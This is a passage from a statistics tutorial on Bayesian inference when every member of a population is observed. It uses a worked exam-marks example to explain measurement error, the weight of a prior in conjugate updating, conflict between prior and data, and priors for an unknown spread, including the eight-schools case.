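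Few people would choose such a prior on purpose, but a convenient one can have the same effect. Jeffreys considered k = 1/2 and judged it too large. That value leaves no probability for mixed populations, so a single black raven would make Flora certain that all ten were black, and a white one after that would leave her with no posterior. The same thing would happen in the exam if her prior allowed no mark above 65. Zabell points out that giving a hypothesis zero probability amounts to being certain that it is false, not to being neutral about it.

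Flora would presumably accept that the tenth raven is black and look for a better prior, although Bayes' rule doesn't tell her how to find one. This does little harm to the population's own summary, because the correct answer is on the list, but it does more to anything else she wanted to infer from the same prior.

You can check for this problem by imagining extreme lists before seeing the real one, such as ten identical marks, or a mark of 0 or 100, and confirming that the prior allows them. The normal priors used here allow such lists because a normal distribution gives some density to every number. Theorems about the prior's influence fading as data accumulate require a similar condition on the prior's support.

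### When the recorded values are inexact

So far every mark has been correct. Now suppose examiners are inconsistent, and each recorded mark differs from the candidate's true mark by an error with standard deviation 5. The true mark is the one a perfectly consistent examiner would have given. The recorded marks still average 52, but we want the mean of the ten true marks, which nobody has observed.

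The true marks still have a σ of 10, and Flora and Simon have the same priors as before, centred on 40 and 60 with standard deviations of 5. The calculation is easiest in variances, which are squared standard deviations.

1. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average. The variance of the average error is 5²/10 = 2.5.
2. Before she sees any marks, Flora's variance for the typical mark is 5² = 25. These ten candidates may also be better or worse than typical, which adds 10²/10 = 10. Her variance for the mean of their true marks is therefore 35, and so is Simon's.
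3. Under a normal model, each of them averages the recorded mean and the centre of the prior, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. The recorded mean gets 35/37.5, or 14/15, and the prior gets 1/15.
4. Flora's estimate is (14 × 52 + 40)/15 = 51.2. Simon's is (14 × 52 + 60)/15 = 52.5.

They now disagree by 1.3 marks about ten people, even though they have seen all ten results. The disagreement is moderate, since each estimate has a posterior standard deviation of about 1.5.

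| Error in the recorded marks | Flora's estimate | Simon's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Standard deviation 2, independent | 51.9 | 52.1 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation 5, independent | 51.2 | 52.5 | 1.3 |
| Standard deviation 5, the same error in all ten marks | 47.0 | 55.3 | 8.3 |

In the bottom row, a single examiner marked every script and may have been harsh or lenient throughout. The errors then don't cancel, so the variance of the average error is 25 instead of 2.5, and the prior's share rises from 1/15 to 5/12. An error like this is easy to miss because it doesn't make the recorded marks more spread out.

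Errors affect individual results as well. If the errors are independent, the estimate of a candidate's true mark gives 80 per cent of the weight to the recorded mark and 20 per cent to the estimated typical mark, which is now 48 for Flora and 54.7 for Simon. For the best candidate, with a recorded 68, Flora's estimate is 64.0 and Simon's is 65.3. If a distinction requires 65, that candidate earns one by Simon's estimate but not by Flora's.

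The usual survey formula does not show this, since it gives a standard error of zero at a full count however unreliable the measurements are. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* lists errors in people's answers among the problems that need a statistical model.

Sancibrián (2024), in *Estimation uncertainty in repeated finite populations*, makes the same distinction without using priors. Observing every member removes sampling uncertainty but leaves measurement uncertainty. One of his examples is a dataset of 7,585 American police departments. The yearly numbers of lethal encounters with police are on record, but they are only a noisy measure of a department's underlying tendency towards violence.

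The question was how many lethal encounters there would have been if the ten largest departments had shared the characteristics specific to Chicago's department. The conventional 90 per cent interval, which treats the departments as a small sample from a much larger population, runs from 545 to 700. Sancibrián's interval runs from 565 to 667. It is about a third narrower because no department is missing, but still about a hundred encounters wide.

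His method needs several measurements of each member, and repeated measurement would help Flora and Simon too. The board cannot add candidates, but it can have the scripts marked again, although sending them back to the same harsh examiner would not help. Four independent markings of each script would halve the standard deviation of the errors to 2.5 and reduce the gap between the two estimates from 1.3 to 0.35.

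You can easily check this in a real analysis by running it twice, with priors as far apart as Flora's and Simon's, and comparing the two population summaries. If the list is complete and the values are exact, they should agree to the last decimal place. If they don't, the program is probably reporting the process mean, predicting a value that it treats as missing, or allowing for measurement error.

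## Step three: for the process or a new member, compute the prior's weight with the normal-normal model

If the target is the process mean μ or an eleventh mark, two runs with different priors should give different answers. The simplest way to calculate the difference is with the normal-normal model, which treats the marks as draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a known standard deviation σ, and uses a normal prior for μ. We keep σ at 10 and leave the case of an unknown σ to step four. Flora and Simon keep their priors from step two, N(40, 5²) and N(60, 5²).

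A normal prior is conjugate to this model, which means the posterior is also normal. Updating therefore changes only the centre and width of Flora's distribution.

### Deriving the posterior

Textbooks write this result in several notations, and Murphy (2007) warns in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* that this can confuse students. The algebra is shortest if we write the prior's variance τ² as σ²/κ₀, where κ₀ = 100/25 = 4 for both people. Let m₀ be the centre of the prior.

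1. A normal density is proportional to exp(−d²/2v), where d is the distance from the centre and v is the variance. The prior is therefore proportional to exp(−κ₀(μ − m₀)²/2σ²).
2. The likelihood is the product of n such densities, one for each mark, so the squared distances add up in the exponent. Their sum is Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − μ)², where ȳ is the mean of the marks. The first part is 896 for the exam whatever μ is, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total. Only n and ȳ still matter.
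3. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents. Apart from the factor −1/2σ², Flora now has 4(μ − 40)² + 10(μ − 52)², which expands to 14μ² − 1,360μ + 33,440.
4. Completing the square means rewriting this as one squared term plus a constant. The result is 14(μ − 48.6)² + 411. The constant doesn't contain μ, so it cancels too.

What remains is a normal density with mean 48.6 and variance 100/14. The same steps with letters instead of numbers give

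posterior mean = (κ₀m₀ + nȳ)/(κ₀ + n)

posterior variance = σ²/(κ₀ + n)

Simon's posterior mean is (4 × 60 + 10 × 52)/14 = 54.3. Both people have a posterior standard deviation of 10/√14, or 2.67.

### How many marks a prior is worth

κ₀ plays the same role as n in both formulas. Flora reaches the same posterior as if she had begun with no opinion and seen fourteen marks, ten from the list and four averaging 40. Murphy therefore calls κ₀ the prior's "equivalent sample size". We call it the prior sample size. We call κ₀/(κ₀ + n) the prior weight because it is the share of the posterior mean that comes from the prior. After ten marks, the prior weight is 4/14, or 0.286.

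We now compare someone who thinks the typical mark is 40, give or take 2, with someone who thinks it is 40, give or take 20. All four people in this table have seen the same ten marks.

| Standard deviation of a prior centred on 40 | Prior sample size | Prior weight | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.71 | 43.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.29 | 48.6 | 2.7 |
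| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 50.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 51.7 | 3.1 |

Halving the prior's standard deviation makes the prior count for four times as many marks, so people who choose a width casually may give it more weight than they realise. A prior of "give or take 2" outweighs the whole list, even though it sounds like a modest claim about an exam.

The prior sample size also depends on σ. If candidates varied more, with a standard deviation of 15, Flora would learn less about μ from each mark, and the same prior would be worth nine marks instead of four.

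The prior also counts as a number of observations in other conjugate models. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) lists several. For a proportion, such as the share of candidates who score 50 or more, the conjugate prior is Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b) and counts as a + b observations. A Beta(2, 2) prior therefore counts as four candidates. Six of the ten on the list scored 50 or more, so the posterior mean is (2 + 6)/(4 + 10) = 0.57, and the prior's weight is again 4/14.

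In models with many linked parameters, the count is less reliable. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) examines a model of how a set of variables relate to one another. Judging by the updating formula, the prior appears to be worth ν observations, but its actual worth can differ from ν because it also depends on how the variables are correlated.

### Where four marks might come from

Flora might base her prior on past results. If the paper changes from year to year, a thousand old marks don't make the prior worth a thousand marks. In step one, the paper's difficulty shifted everyone's mark by an amount with a standard deviation of 6. Even if Flora has enough years of results to know the long-run average exactly, this year's μ can still differ from it by 6 or so, which gives her prior a variance of 36 and a prior sample size of 100/36, or 2.8. If she has only last year's results, both papers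 may have been unusual, so the variance is 72 and the prior is worth 1.4 marks, however many people sat last year's exam. To justify a prior worth four marks, she would need to know something about this particular paper, perhaps from reading the questions.

*Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from medicine, a trial of the drug secukinumab for a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. The investigators gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to six, because eight earlier trials had already recorded how 513 patients responded to a placebo. The response rates in those trials ranged from 12 to 37 per cent, so a new trial's rate could easily differ from the average. By the method Neuenschwander and colleagues prefer, the 513 earlier patients provided about as much information as 36 patients in the new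 trial would. That is still six times the size of the new placebo group, so roughly 86 per cent of the weight in estimating the placebo response would come from the prior.

### The floor under the prior weight

The prior weight shrinks as n grows, but n can't exceed the population size N, so the weight can't fall below κ₀/(κ₀ + N). The next table shows how much Flora and Simon still disagree about μ after every member has been observed, for populations of different sizes with an observed mean of 52. Its last column gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one statement about μ.

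| Members, all observed | Prior weight | Flora's estimate of μ | Simon's estimate of μ | Gap | Posterior standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 48.6 | 54.3 | 5.7 | 2.67 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 51.95 | 52.03 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

After ten marks, Flora and Simon disagree most about whether μ is above 51.4, the point halfway between their estimates. Flora gives this a probability of 14 per cent and Simon 86 per cent, although both have seen all ten marks and neither has made a mistake.

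The gap shrinks faster than the total variation distance. With these priors, the gap is 80/(4 + n) and the posterior standard deviation is 10/√(4 + n), so for large n the gap falls as 1/n and the standard deviation only as 1/√n. Going from 100 members to 1,000 divides the gap by almost ten but the standard deviation by about three. The ratio of the two, 8/√(4 + n), determines the total variation distance, which therefore also falls as 1/√n for large n.

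For a population of 1,000, Flora and Simon would report nearly the same estimate, but their probabilities that μ is above 52 would still differ by ten percentage points. Reducing that difference to five points would take about 4,100 members. An exam board that needs μ to the nearest mark can ignore the prior at N = 1,000, but the prior still matters somewhat if the board has promised to rewrite the exam paper should μ be below 52.

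### Predicting an eleventh mark

The best guess for a new candidate's mark is the same as for μ, 48.6 for Flora and 54.3 for Simon, but the uncertainty is larger. Murphy shows that the new mark's variance is the variance of μ plus the variance of a candidate's mark around μ. Here that is 100/14 + 100 = 107.1, so the standard deviation is 10.35.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from variation between candidates, and Flora and Simon agree about that variation. Their predictions are therefore much closer than their opinions about μ. The total variation distance between the predictions is 0.22. Flora gives the eleventh candidate a 13 per cent chance of scoring above 60, and Simon gives 29 per cent.

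If they predict the average mark of k new candidates, some of the variation between candidates cancels out, and the second part of the variance is 100/k.

| Target, after ten marks | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| One new mark | 10.35 | 0.22 |
| Average of 10 new marks | 4.14 | 0.51 |
| Average of 100 new marks | 2.85 | 0.68 |
| Process mean μ | 2.67 | 0.71 |

The gap between the two best guesses is 5.7 marks in every row, but it matters more as the target becomes less noisy. Someone advising one more candidate can therefore be less careful about the prior than someone planning for a hundred.

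### Exact values do not make σ zero

Every mark on the list is exact, but that does not make σ zero. If we set σ to zero, the formulas would give κ₀ = 0, a posterior mean of 52 and a posterior standard deviation of zero. Flora and Simon would then agree perfectly about μ and every future candidate.

Setting σ to zero is a mistake here, because σ describes how far different candidates' marks fall from μ, not measurement error. It would mean assuming that everyone who sits the exam gets the same mark, but the marks on the list run from 37 to 68.

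The usual vocabulary probably encourages the mistake. Murphy calls σ² the variance of the "observation noise", which suits repeated measurements of one fixed quantity with an imperfect instrument. The worked example in *Conjugate Families*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, is closer to the exam. It concerns the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in people with a history of concussion. The chapter sets σ to 0.5 cubic centimetres because volumes vary that much from person to person, so a better scanner would not reduce it. The prior for the average volume is N(6.5, 0.4²) and the data are 25 college football players with a mean of 5.735. The prior carries as much information as 0.5²/0.4², or about 1.6, players. It gets 6 per cent of the weight, and the posterior mean is 5.78.

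Any measurement error increases the prior's weight. In step two the examiners' inconsistency had a standard deviation of 5, so each recorded mark has a variance of 100 + 25 = 125 around μ. The same priors are then worth 125/25 = 5 marks, and their weight rises from 0.286 to 0.333. Perfect marking would reduce the weight only to 0.286.

### What conjugacy buys

According to *Bayes Rules!*, conjugate priors are useful because they make the posterior easy to calculate and its formula shows how much comes from the prior and how much from the data. The chapter also notes that the posterior mean must lie between the prior mean and the mean of the data, so a value outside that range indicates an arithmetic error.

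A third benefit for a finite population is that one can solve the formulas backwards. To find when Flora and Simon would come within one mark of each other, the board can set 80/(4 + n) equal to 1, which gives n = 76, so ten candidates are too few. The board can also calculate how vague both priors would have to be for ten marks to suffice. The weight must be at most 1/20, so the prior sample size must be at most 0.53 and the prior standard deviation at least 13.8. Anyone with a definite opinion about the exam is unlikely to accept a prior that wide. Neither calculation requires the marks, so the board could have done both before the exam.

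The drawback is that a normal prior must be symmetric about a single peak. If Flora had heard that the paper was either very easy or very hard, but not which, no normal distribution would represent what she knew. *Bayes Rules!* adds that a normal prior can never be completely flat, only very wide, although this rarely matters in practice. A much more serious problem arises when the prior and the data are far apart.

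### When the prior and the marks conflict

A third person, Ruth, has the prior N(0, 5²), perhaps because she thinks the board reports marks as points above or below the national average. Her prior is also worth four marks. After she sees the list, with its mean of 52, her posterior mean is (4 × 0 + 10 × 52)/14 = 37.1, and her posterior standard deviation is 2.67, the same as Flora's and Simon's.

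Ruth would report with 95 per cent confidence that μ is between 31.9 and 42.4. Eight of the ten marks are above that range. Her estimate is 7.4 prior standard deviations from 0 and 4.7 standard errors below 52, so it makes no sense in light of either her prior or the marks. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) describes this as an "undesirable compromise" and traces it to the thin tails of the normal distribution. The prior and the likelihood both fall so steeply away from their peaks that values near either peak become less probable than values in between.

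The posterior alone does not show whether the prior and the data conflict. Its precision, which is one divided by its variance, is the prior's precision plus that of the data (fiveMinuteStats), so data always make the posterior narrower than the prior, even when they contradict it. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, write that conjugate updating averages the conflict away, "giving a false sense of certainty".

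The derivation shows where the warning went. Completing the square left a constant, 411 for Flora, which cancelled because it didn't contain μ. In general it is

κ₀n/(κ₀ + n) × (ȳ − m₀)²

and it grows with the distance between the prior's centre and the data. For Ruth it is 7,726. If we rescue this number, divide it by σ² and take the square root, we get the distance from m₀ to ȳ in units of the standard deviation that she should have expected for ȳ before seeing any marks, √(τ² + σ²/n), or 5.9. That distance is 1.4 for Simon, 2.0 for Flora and 8.8 for Ruth.

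*On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) turns the distance into a tail probability, the probability under a person's prior of a mean at least this far from the prior's centre. It is 0.18 for Simon, 0.04 for Flora and about 10⁻¹⁸ for Ruth. Flora's result is a little surprising, but not enough to make her abandon her prior. Ruth's shows that something has gone wrong, and she ought to find out what before she reports anything. The same paper advises against widening the prior until the test passes, because that biases the analysis.

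When the prior and the data conflict, the answer also becomes sensitive to details of the prior that nobody chose with care. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) shows this for normal data with standard deviation 1 and a N(0.5, 1) prior. When the data gave a tail probability of 0.81, small changes to the prior made little difference. When twenty values averaged 4.09, the tail probability was 0.0005 and the analysis was no longer robust to such changes. In the exam, increasing the prior standard deviation from 5 to 6 moves Simon's estimate by half a mark and Ruth's by 3.6 marks.

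Evans and Moshonov (2006) point out in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* that enough data can overcome a conflict of this kind. Ruth would need 204 marks to bring her estimate within one mark of 52, but the exam has ten, so she has to deal with the prior.

The prior sample size is four for all three people, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, object that most methods for calculating it ignore the data and so treat every prior as beneficial. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, stress that a prior's information differs from its effect. Step five covers measures of the effect.

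Walter and Coolen's remedy is to use a set of priors and report the range of answers. The set must include priors of different strengths. Suppose the centre can be anywhere from 40 to 60 and every prior has a sample size of four marks. The posterior means then span 5.7 marks, whether the ten marks average 52 or 80. If the prior sample size can also vary from 1 to 4, the range is still 5.7 marks wide for an average of 52, but for an average of 80 it widens to 9.6, from 68.6 to 78.2. The extra width indicates a conflict between the priors and the data that a single conjugate prior would not show.

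### Priors with heavier tails

Another remedy is to use a prior with heavier tails, such as a Student-t distribution. It resembles a normal distribution near its centre but gives more probability to values far from it. Neuenschwander and colleagues note that such a prior has less influence the more it conflicts with the data. The table compares normal priors with fairly heavy-tailed t priors that have 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 5.

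| Centre of the prior | Estimate of μ, normal prior | Estimate of μ, t prior | Posterior standard deviation, normal prior | Posterior standard deviation, t prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (Simon) | 54.3 | 54.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 40 (Flora) | 48.6 | 49.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 42.9 | 50.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0 (Ruth) | 37.1 | 51.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The choice of prior hardly changes the estimate for Simon, but it moves Flora's by one mark and Ruth's by fourteen. With normal priors, the estimate gets worse in proportion to the error in the prior's centre. With t priors, a centre of 0 does less harm than a centre of 40, because 52 is so far into the tail of a prior centred at 0 that the prior is nearly flat there.

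With this t prior, we no longer have a single count of marks. The formulas that Neuenschwander and colleagues compare give the prior a weight of 2, 2.9 or 5 marks.

Choosing a heavy-tailed prior also means deciding in advance that the data will override it in any serious conflict. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* defends this on the assumption that the data are trustworthy and their model is correct, and concedes that the assumption is strong. Complete observation supports only the first part of that assumption. The marks are exact, but they might still not behave like draws from a normal distribution, and Ruth's surprise could be the first sign of that.

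Mixtures are a compromise that keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose Flora's prior is 80 per cent N(40, 5²) and 20 per cent a vague alternative, N(50, 20²), in case she has misjudged the exam altogether. Each part updates by the usual formula, to means of 48.6 and 52.0. The weights update by Bayes' rule. The density of the observed mean, 52, was 0.0086 under the first part and 0.0196 under the second, so the first part's weight falls from 0.80 to 0.64, and the combined estimate is 49.8. If Ruth used the same mixture but with her own prior as the first part, that part's weight would fall to practically zero and her estimate would be just under 52.

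The FDA, the American medicines regulator, discusses such priors in draft guidance on Bayesian trials, because companies testing a drug on children may want to borrow results from adults. It calls them a simple way to borrow less when the old and new results disagree, and sees choosing the weights as the main difficulty. Flora's 80 per cent is a judgement about how likely her own prior is to apply, and ten marks are too few to correct it much.

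### When a computer makes conjugacy unnecessary

Conjugate priors mattered most when people had to do the integrals by hand. *Bayes Rules!* gives the example of a prior for a proportion π with density e − e^π. After 10 successes in 50 trials, the posterior has no familiar form, and finding its mean, 0.209, requires an awkward integral. The conjugate Beta(1, 2) prior has nearly the same shape and gives a posterior mean of 11/53, or 0.208, without integration.

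With one unknown, a computer can skip both methods and instead list the values of μ from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1, then apply Bayes' rule to the whole list, as Flora and Simon did for the two coins. This works for any prior one can write down.

With many unknowns the list becomes too long, so statisticians simulate draws from the posterior instead. Markov chain Monte Carlo does this by moving step by step through the possible parameter values, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. A more obvious method is to draw values of μ from the prior, simulate ten marks from each, and keep the values that reproduce the observed marks. *Bayes Rules!* explains that this fails for continuous measurements because practically no simulated set of marks will match exactly, even among millions.

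Simulation produces many numbers but no formula from which to read the prior's weight. Neuenschwander and colleagues had this problem with the placebo data, where the prior itself came from a simulation. They fitted a mixture of two beta distributions to the simulated values, which described them very well and made the later calculations easy again. Mixtures of conjugate priors can approximate any prior as closely as one likes, so choosing an unusually shaped prior doesn't always mean giving up calculating with formulas.

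For a single mean with σ known, it makes sense to do the conjugate calculation first, even if a computer will do the final one. With Flora's normal prior, the program should return 48.6 and 2.67. Once it does, she can replace that prior with the one she actually believes.

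## Step four: allow for an unknown spread, above all when members are few

Step three kept σ at 10, which is close to the standard deviation of the ten marks, 9.98. But the two are different quantities, just as 52 and μ are. Flora knows 9.98 exactly because she can calculate it from the list. The process standard deviation σ is how much marks would have varied over an endless run of candidates, and she has only ten marks to estimate it from.

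Uncertainty about σ matters even to someone who only wants to know μ. Flora's prior for the typical mark carries as much weight as four observed marks if σ is 10, 1.9 if σ is 6.9, and 13 if σ is 18.2. The list of marks doesn't rule out either 6.9 or 18.2, and her estimate of μ would be 50.1 with the first and 45.2 with the second.

### A population of two

In *Analysis of Variance*, Gelman (2005) describes an experiment with only two groups, but so much data on each that we know both group effects almost perfectly. We therefore also know the variance of these two effects almost perfectly, since it is half their squared difference. But our estimate of the variance of the process that generated them has only one degree of freedom. Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information about spread. N values give N − 1 of them, because one is used to estimate the mean, so two values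 give only one, their difference.

Suppose only two people had sat the exam, scoring 48 and 56. Their mean is again 52, their squared distances from it add up to 32, and their standard deviation is √32, or 5.66. To infer σ we also need a prior. A standard choice is flat for μ and proportional to 1/σ² for σ². This spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of σ, so σ is as likely to be between 5 and 10 as between 10 and 20. The posterior for σ² is then the sum of squares divided by a chi-squared variable with N − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of N − 1 squared standard normal draws. The last two rows of the table assume larger populations with the same standard deviation as the ten marks.

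| Members, all observed | Standard deviation of the values | 95% interval for σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.66 | 2.5 to 180 |
| 10 | 9.98 | 6.9 to 18.2 |
| 100 | 9.98 | 8.8 to 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.98 | 9.6 to 10.4 |

The upper limit of 180 is so high because two marks give little information about σ. If σ were 180, two candidates would still score within 8 marks of each other about one time in forty. Two similar marks may come from a process that varies little, or from two people who happened to do about equally well.

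This posterior is also absurd because it puts 9 per cent of its probability on standard deviations above 50, which are impossible when marks run from 0 to 100. The prior didn't take that known range into account.

In *Analysis of variance*, Gelman (2006) finds the same difference in precision in real data from a flight-simulator experiment with 5 treatments and 8 airports. The standard deviation of the 8 airport effects and that of the hypothetical population of airports have nearly the same estimate, but the first is estimated much more precisely. The difference is smaller for the 40 residual errors, because 28 degrees of freedom are enough to estimate the standard deviation of their hypothetical population fairly well.

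The more precise number may rarely be needed. Zaslavsky (2005), in *Discussion of "Analysis of Variance"*, writes that he has seldom needed the variance of a finite set of units. People who care about particular units usually want to rank or compare them, and people who want a general law have a larger population in mind. Gelman (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Analysis of Variance"*, accepts that predictions for new groups need the process variance, but points out that it is inherently hard to estimate with only five treatments. One model can supply both numbers, so the analyst only has to decide which to report. Zaslavsky seems right about the exam, because the board would rarely need to know that the ten marks have a standard deviation of 9.98, but it needs σ to predict an eleventh.

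### Updating an opinion about σ

Flora and Simon may have opinions about σ as well as μ. The conjugate prior for σ² is the scaled inverse-chi-squared distribution, which has two settings: a scale σ₀, roughly the value one expects for σ, and degrees of freedom ν₀, which measure how firmly one expects it. Its density is proportional to

(σ²)^−(ν₀/2 + 1) × exp(−ν₀σ₀²/2σ²)

If the prior for μ is flat, averaging the likelihood over μ leaves a function of σ² with the same shape, in which the sum of squares S takes the place of ν₀σ₀². The exponents add as in step three, so the posterior is another scaled inverse-chi-squared distribution, with

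posterior degrees of freedom = ν₀ + N − 1

posterior scale² = (ν₀σ₀² + S)/(ν₀ + N − 1)

The prior therefore counts as ν₀ extra degrees of freedom. Flora expects a σ of 5 and Simon expects 20, each with ν₀ = 5. For the ten marks, Flora's posterior scale is √((5 × 25 + 896)/14), or about 8.5.

| Members, all observed | Prior's share of the posterior scale² | Flora's posterior scale | Simon's posterior scale |
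|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 5.1 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 9.96 | 10.05 |

With only two candidates, each person's estimate of the spread stays close to their prior estimate. Simon's figure is more than three times the standard deviation of the marks, but he hasn't made a mistake, because one difference of 8 marks is weak evidence against a prior belief worth five degrees of freedom.

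Murphy gives a version with a non-flat prior for μ that counts as much as a fixed number of marks, κ₀, whatever the value of σ. The constant that cancelled in step three now remains, because the formula divides it by an unknown σ². It is added to the sum of squares, and the posterior has ν₀ + N degrees of freedom.

This changes the result for Ruth, who expected a typical mark of 0 and confidently reported a range of 31.9 to 42.4. Suppose all three people now share a prior for σ with scale 10 and ν₀ = 5. The posterior scale is 10.3 for Simon, 11.0 for Flora and 24.7 for Ruth. Ruth's 95 per cent interval for μ widens to between 23.1 and 51.2. Her answer is less overconfident than before, but this is because she has concluded that candidates differ enormously, when the real problem is that she misunderstood how the board reports marks.

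### Why μ gets a Student t distribution

If Flora knew σ, her posterior for μ would be normal. Since she doesn't, she has to average normal distributions of different widths, weighted by how probable each σ is. The wide ones make the tails of the average heavier. With the 1/σ² prior and a flat prior on μ, the averaging gives a density proportional to

[1 + N(μ − ȳ)²/S]^−N/2

This is a Student t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the mean of the values. For ten marks it is only a little wider than a normal distribution. For two marks it is a Cauchy distribution, with density proportional to 1/(1 + (μ − 52)²/16), and its tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

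The table gives 95 per cent intervals for μ. Each interval uses a flat prior on μ, so they are all centred on 52 and differ only because of the assumptions about σ.

| Assumption about σ | Ten members | Two members |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the standard deviation of the values | 45.8 to 58.2 | 44.2 to 59.8 |
| Unknown, 1/σ² prior | 44.9 to 59.1 | 1.2 to 102.8 |
| Flora's prior, scale 5 | 46.2 to 57.8 | 43.1 to 60.9 |
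| Simon's prior, scale 20 | 42.2 to 61.8 | 20.2 to 83.8 |

So an opinion about σ affects the answer about μ even when nobody has an opinion about μ. It changes the interval's width but not its centre, so it is easy to overlook if one compares only the estimates. With ten members, treating σ as known makes the interval about a mark too short at each end. With two members the error is serious, because the interval spans only 16 marks when it should cover the whole scale.

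### A prior can look neutral and still fail

Someone with no opinion about σ might give every value the same density. With two marks, this uniform prior gives an improper posterior, meaning that no scaling can make its probabilities add up to 1. After averaging over μ, the likelihood falls in proportion to 1/σ^(N − 1) when σ is large. For N = 2 that is 1/σ, and the area under 1/σ out to infinity is infinite.

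Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, says that in general a uniform prior on σ needs at least three groups to give a proper posterior, and a uniform prior on σ² needs at least four. He finds it awkward that with fewer groups the prior in effect sets σ to infinity before anyone has looked at the data.

Putting an upper limit on σ makes the posterior proper, but then the limit largely determines the answer.

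| Upper limit of the uniform prior | Median of σ, two marks | Median of σ, ten marks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 11 |
| 100 | 23 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 231 | 11 |

The limit makes no practical difference with ten marks. With only two, choosing 1,000 because it sounds safely large means making a strong claim about the exam, whereas there is at least a reason to choose 50.

The standard 1/σ² prior avoids this problem but puts infinite probability near σ = 0, so it works only when the values are measured exactly. Two different exam marks, recorded exactly, rule out a σ of zero. But if the values are estimates, all the differences between them could be error, so σ could be zero and the posterior is again improper.

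### Eight schools

The usual example of this second situation is a study of coaching for the SAT, an American admissions test, in eight schools, which Donald Rubin analysed in 1981. The estimated effects range from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. In his two-level model, each school's true effect is a draw from a normal distribution, and each estimate is the true effect plus error. The unknown spread is the standard deviation of the true effects between schools.

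A classical method estimates the variance between schools by subtracting the variance that error alone would produce from the variance of the eight schools' estimates. The estimates have a variance of 109 and their squared standard errors average 166, so the difference is negative and the method sets the variance between schools to zero. In *Analysis of Variance*, Gelman shows that the posterior also peaks at zero, but that the standard deviation between schools could be as high as 10 or 20. Fixing it at zero would make the estimates for the schools falsely precise.

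School A, which had the estimate of 28, shows how much depends on this number. The standard formulas give these results:

| Standard deviation between schools | Estimated effect in School A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 21.0 |

In a post on Gelman's blog, Phil (2014) averages over the possible values of the standard deviation and gets an effect of about 10 points, with half the probability between 7 and 16. He adds that the prior on the standard deviation hardly matters, provided it doesn't force the value to be very small or very large.

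That condition is easy to break by accident. In his 2006 paper on priors, Gelman compared a uniform prior on the standard deviation with two inverse-gamma priors on the variance, a family equivalent to the scaled inverse-chi-squared. Software examples at the time presented the inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 0.001 as noninformative. With the uniform prior, the posterior supported values up to about 20. With both inverse-gamma parameters set to 1, the prior was concentrated between 0.5 and 5, and the posterior reproduced it. The 0.001 prior was even more sharply peaked near zero. Making the parameters smaller doesn't help, since the posterior has no proper limit as they approach zero.

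When he kept only the first three schools, the uniform prior also failed, giving a long tail of implausibly high values. A half-Cauchy prior with scale 25 removed most of that tail. This prior peaks at zero and declines slowly, so it makes very large values less likely without ruling them out.

### Choosing a prior for the spread

A weakly informative prior, in Gelman's sense, is a proper prior that deliberately contains less information than one has. In 2006 he advised starting with a uniform prior on the standard deviation, but using the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy, when there are fewer than about five groups. Polson (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, also argues that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default where a proper prior is necessary. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to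 improve computation*, a 2018 post on Gelman's blog, instead favoured a half-normal with scale 1, which is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero and has much lighter tails than a half-Cauchy.

The evidence against the inverse-gamma prior is mixed. In simulations, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found less bias in the standard deviation under half-t priors in most settings, but the inverse-gamma intervals were generally shorter and contained the true value about as often.

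Anyone copying the scale of 1 should first check the units. Such defaults assume parameters of roughly unit size, according to a reply in *Prior recommendation for scale parameters in hierarchical models too strong?*, a thread on the forum for Stan, a program for Bayesian computation. If Flora used a half-normal prior with scale 1 for the ten marks, her most probable σ would be 5.1, about half the marks' standard deviation. With scale 20 it would be 9.8.

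Medical researchers face the same choice when they combine a few trials. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) reports that, with two to four studies, classical methods often fail to detect differences between studies and so understate the uncertainty about the treatment. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) repeats the advice to put most of the prior probability on small to large differences and only a little on anything larger.

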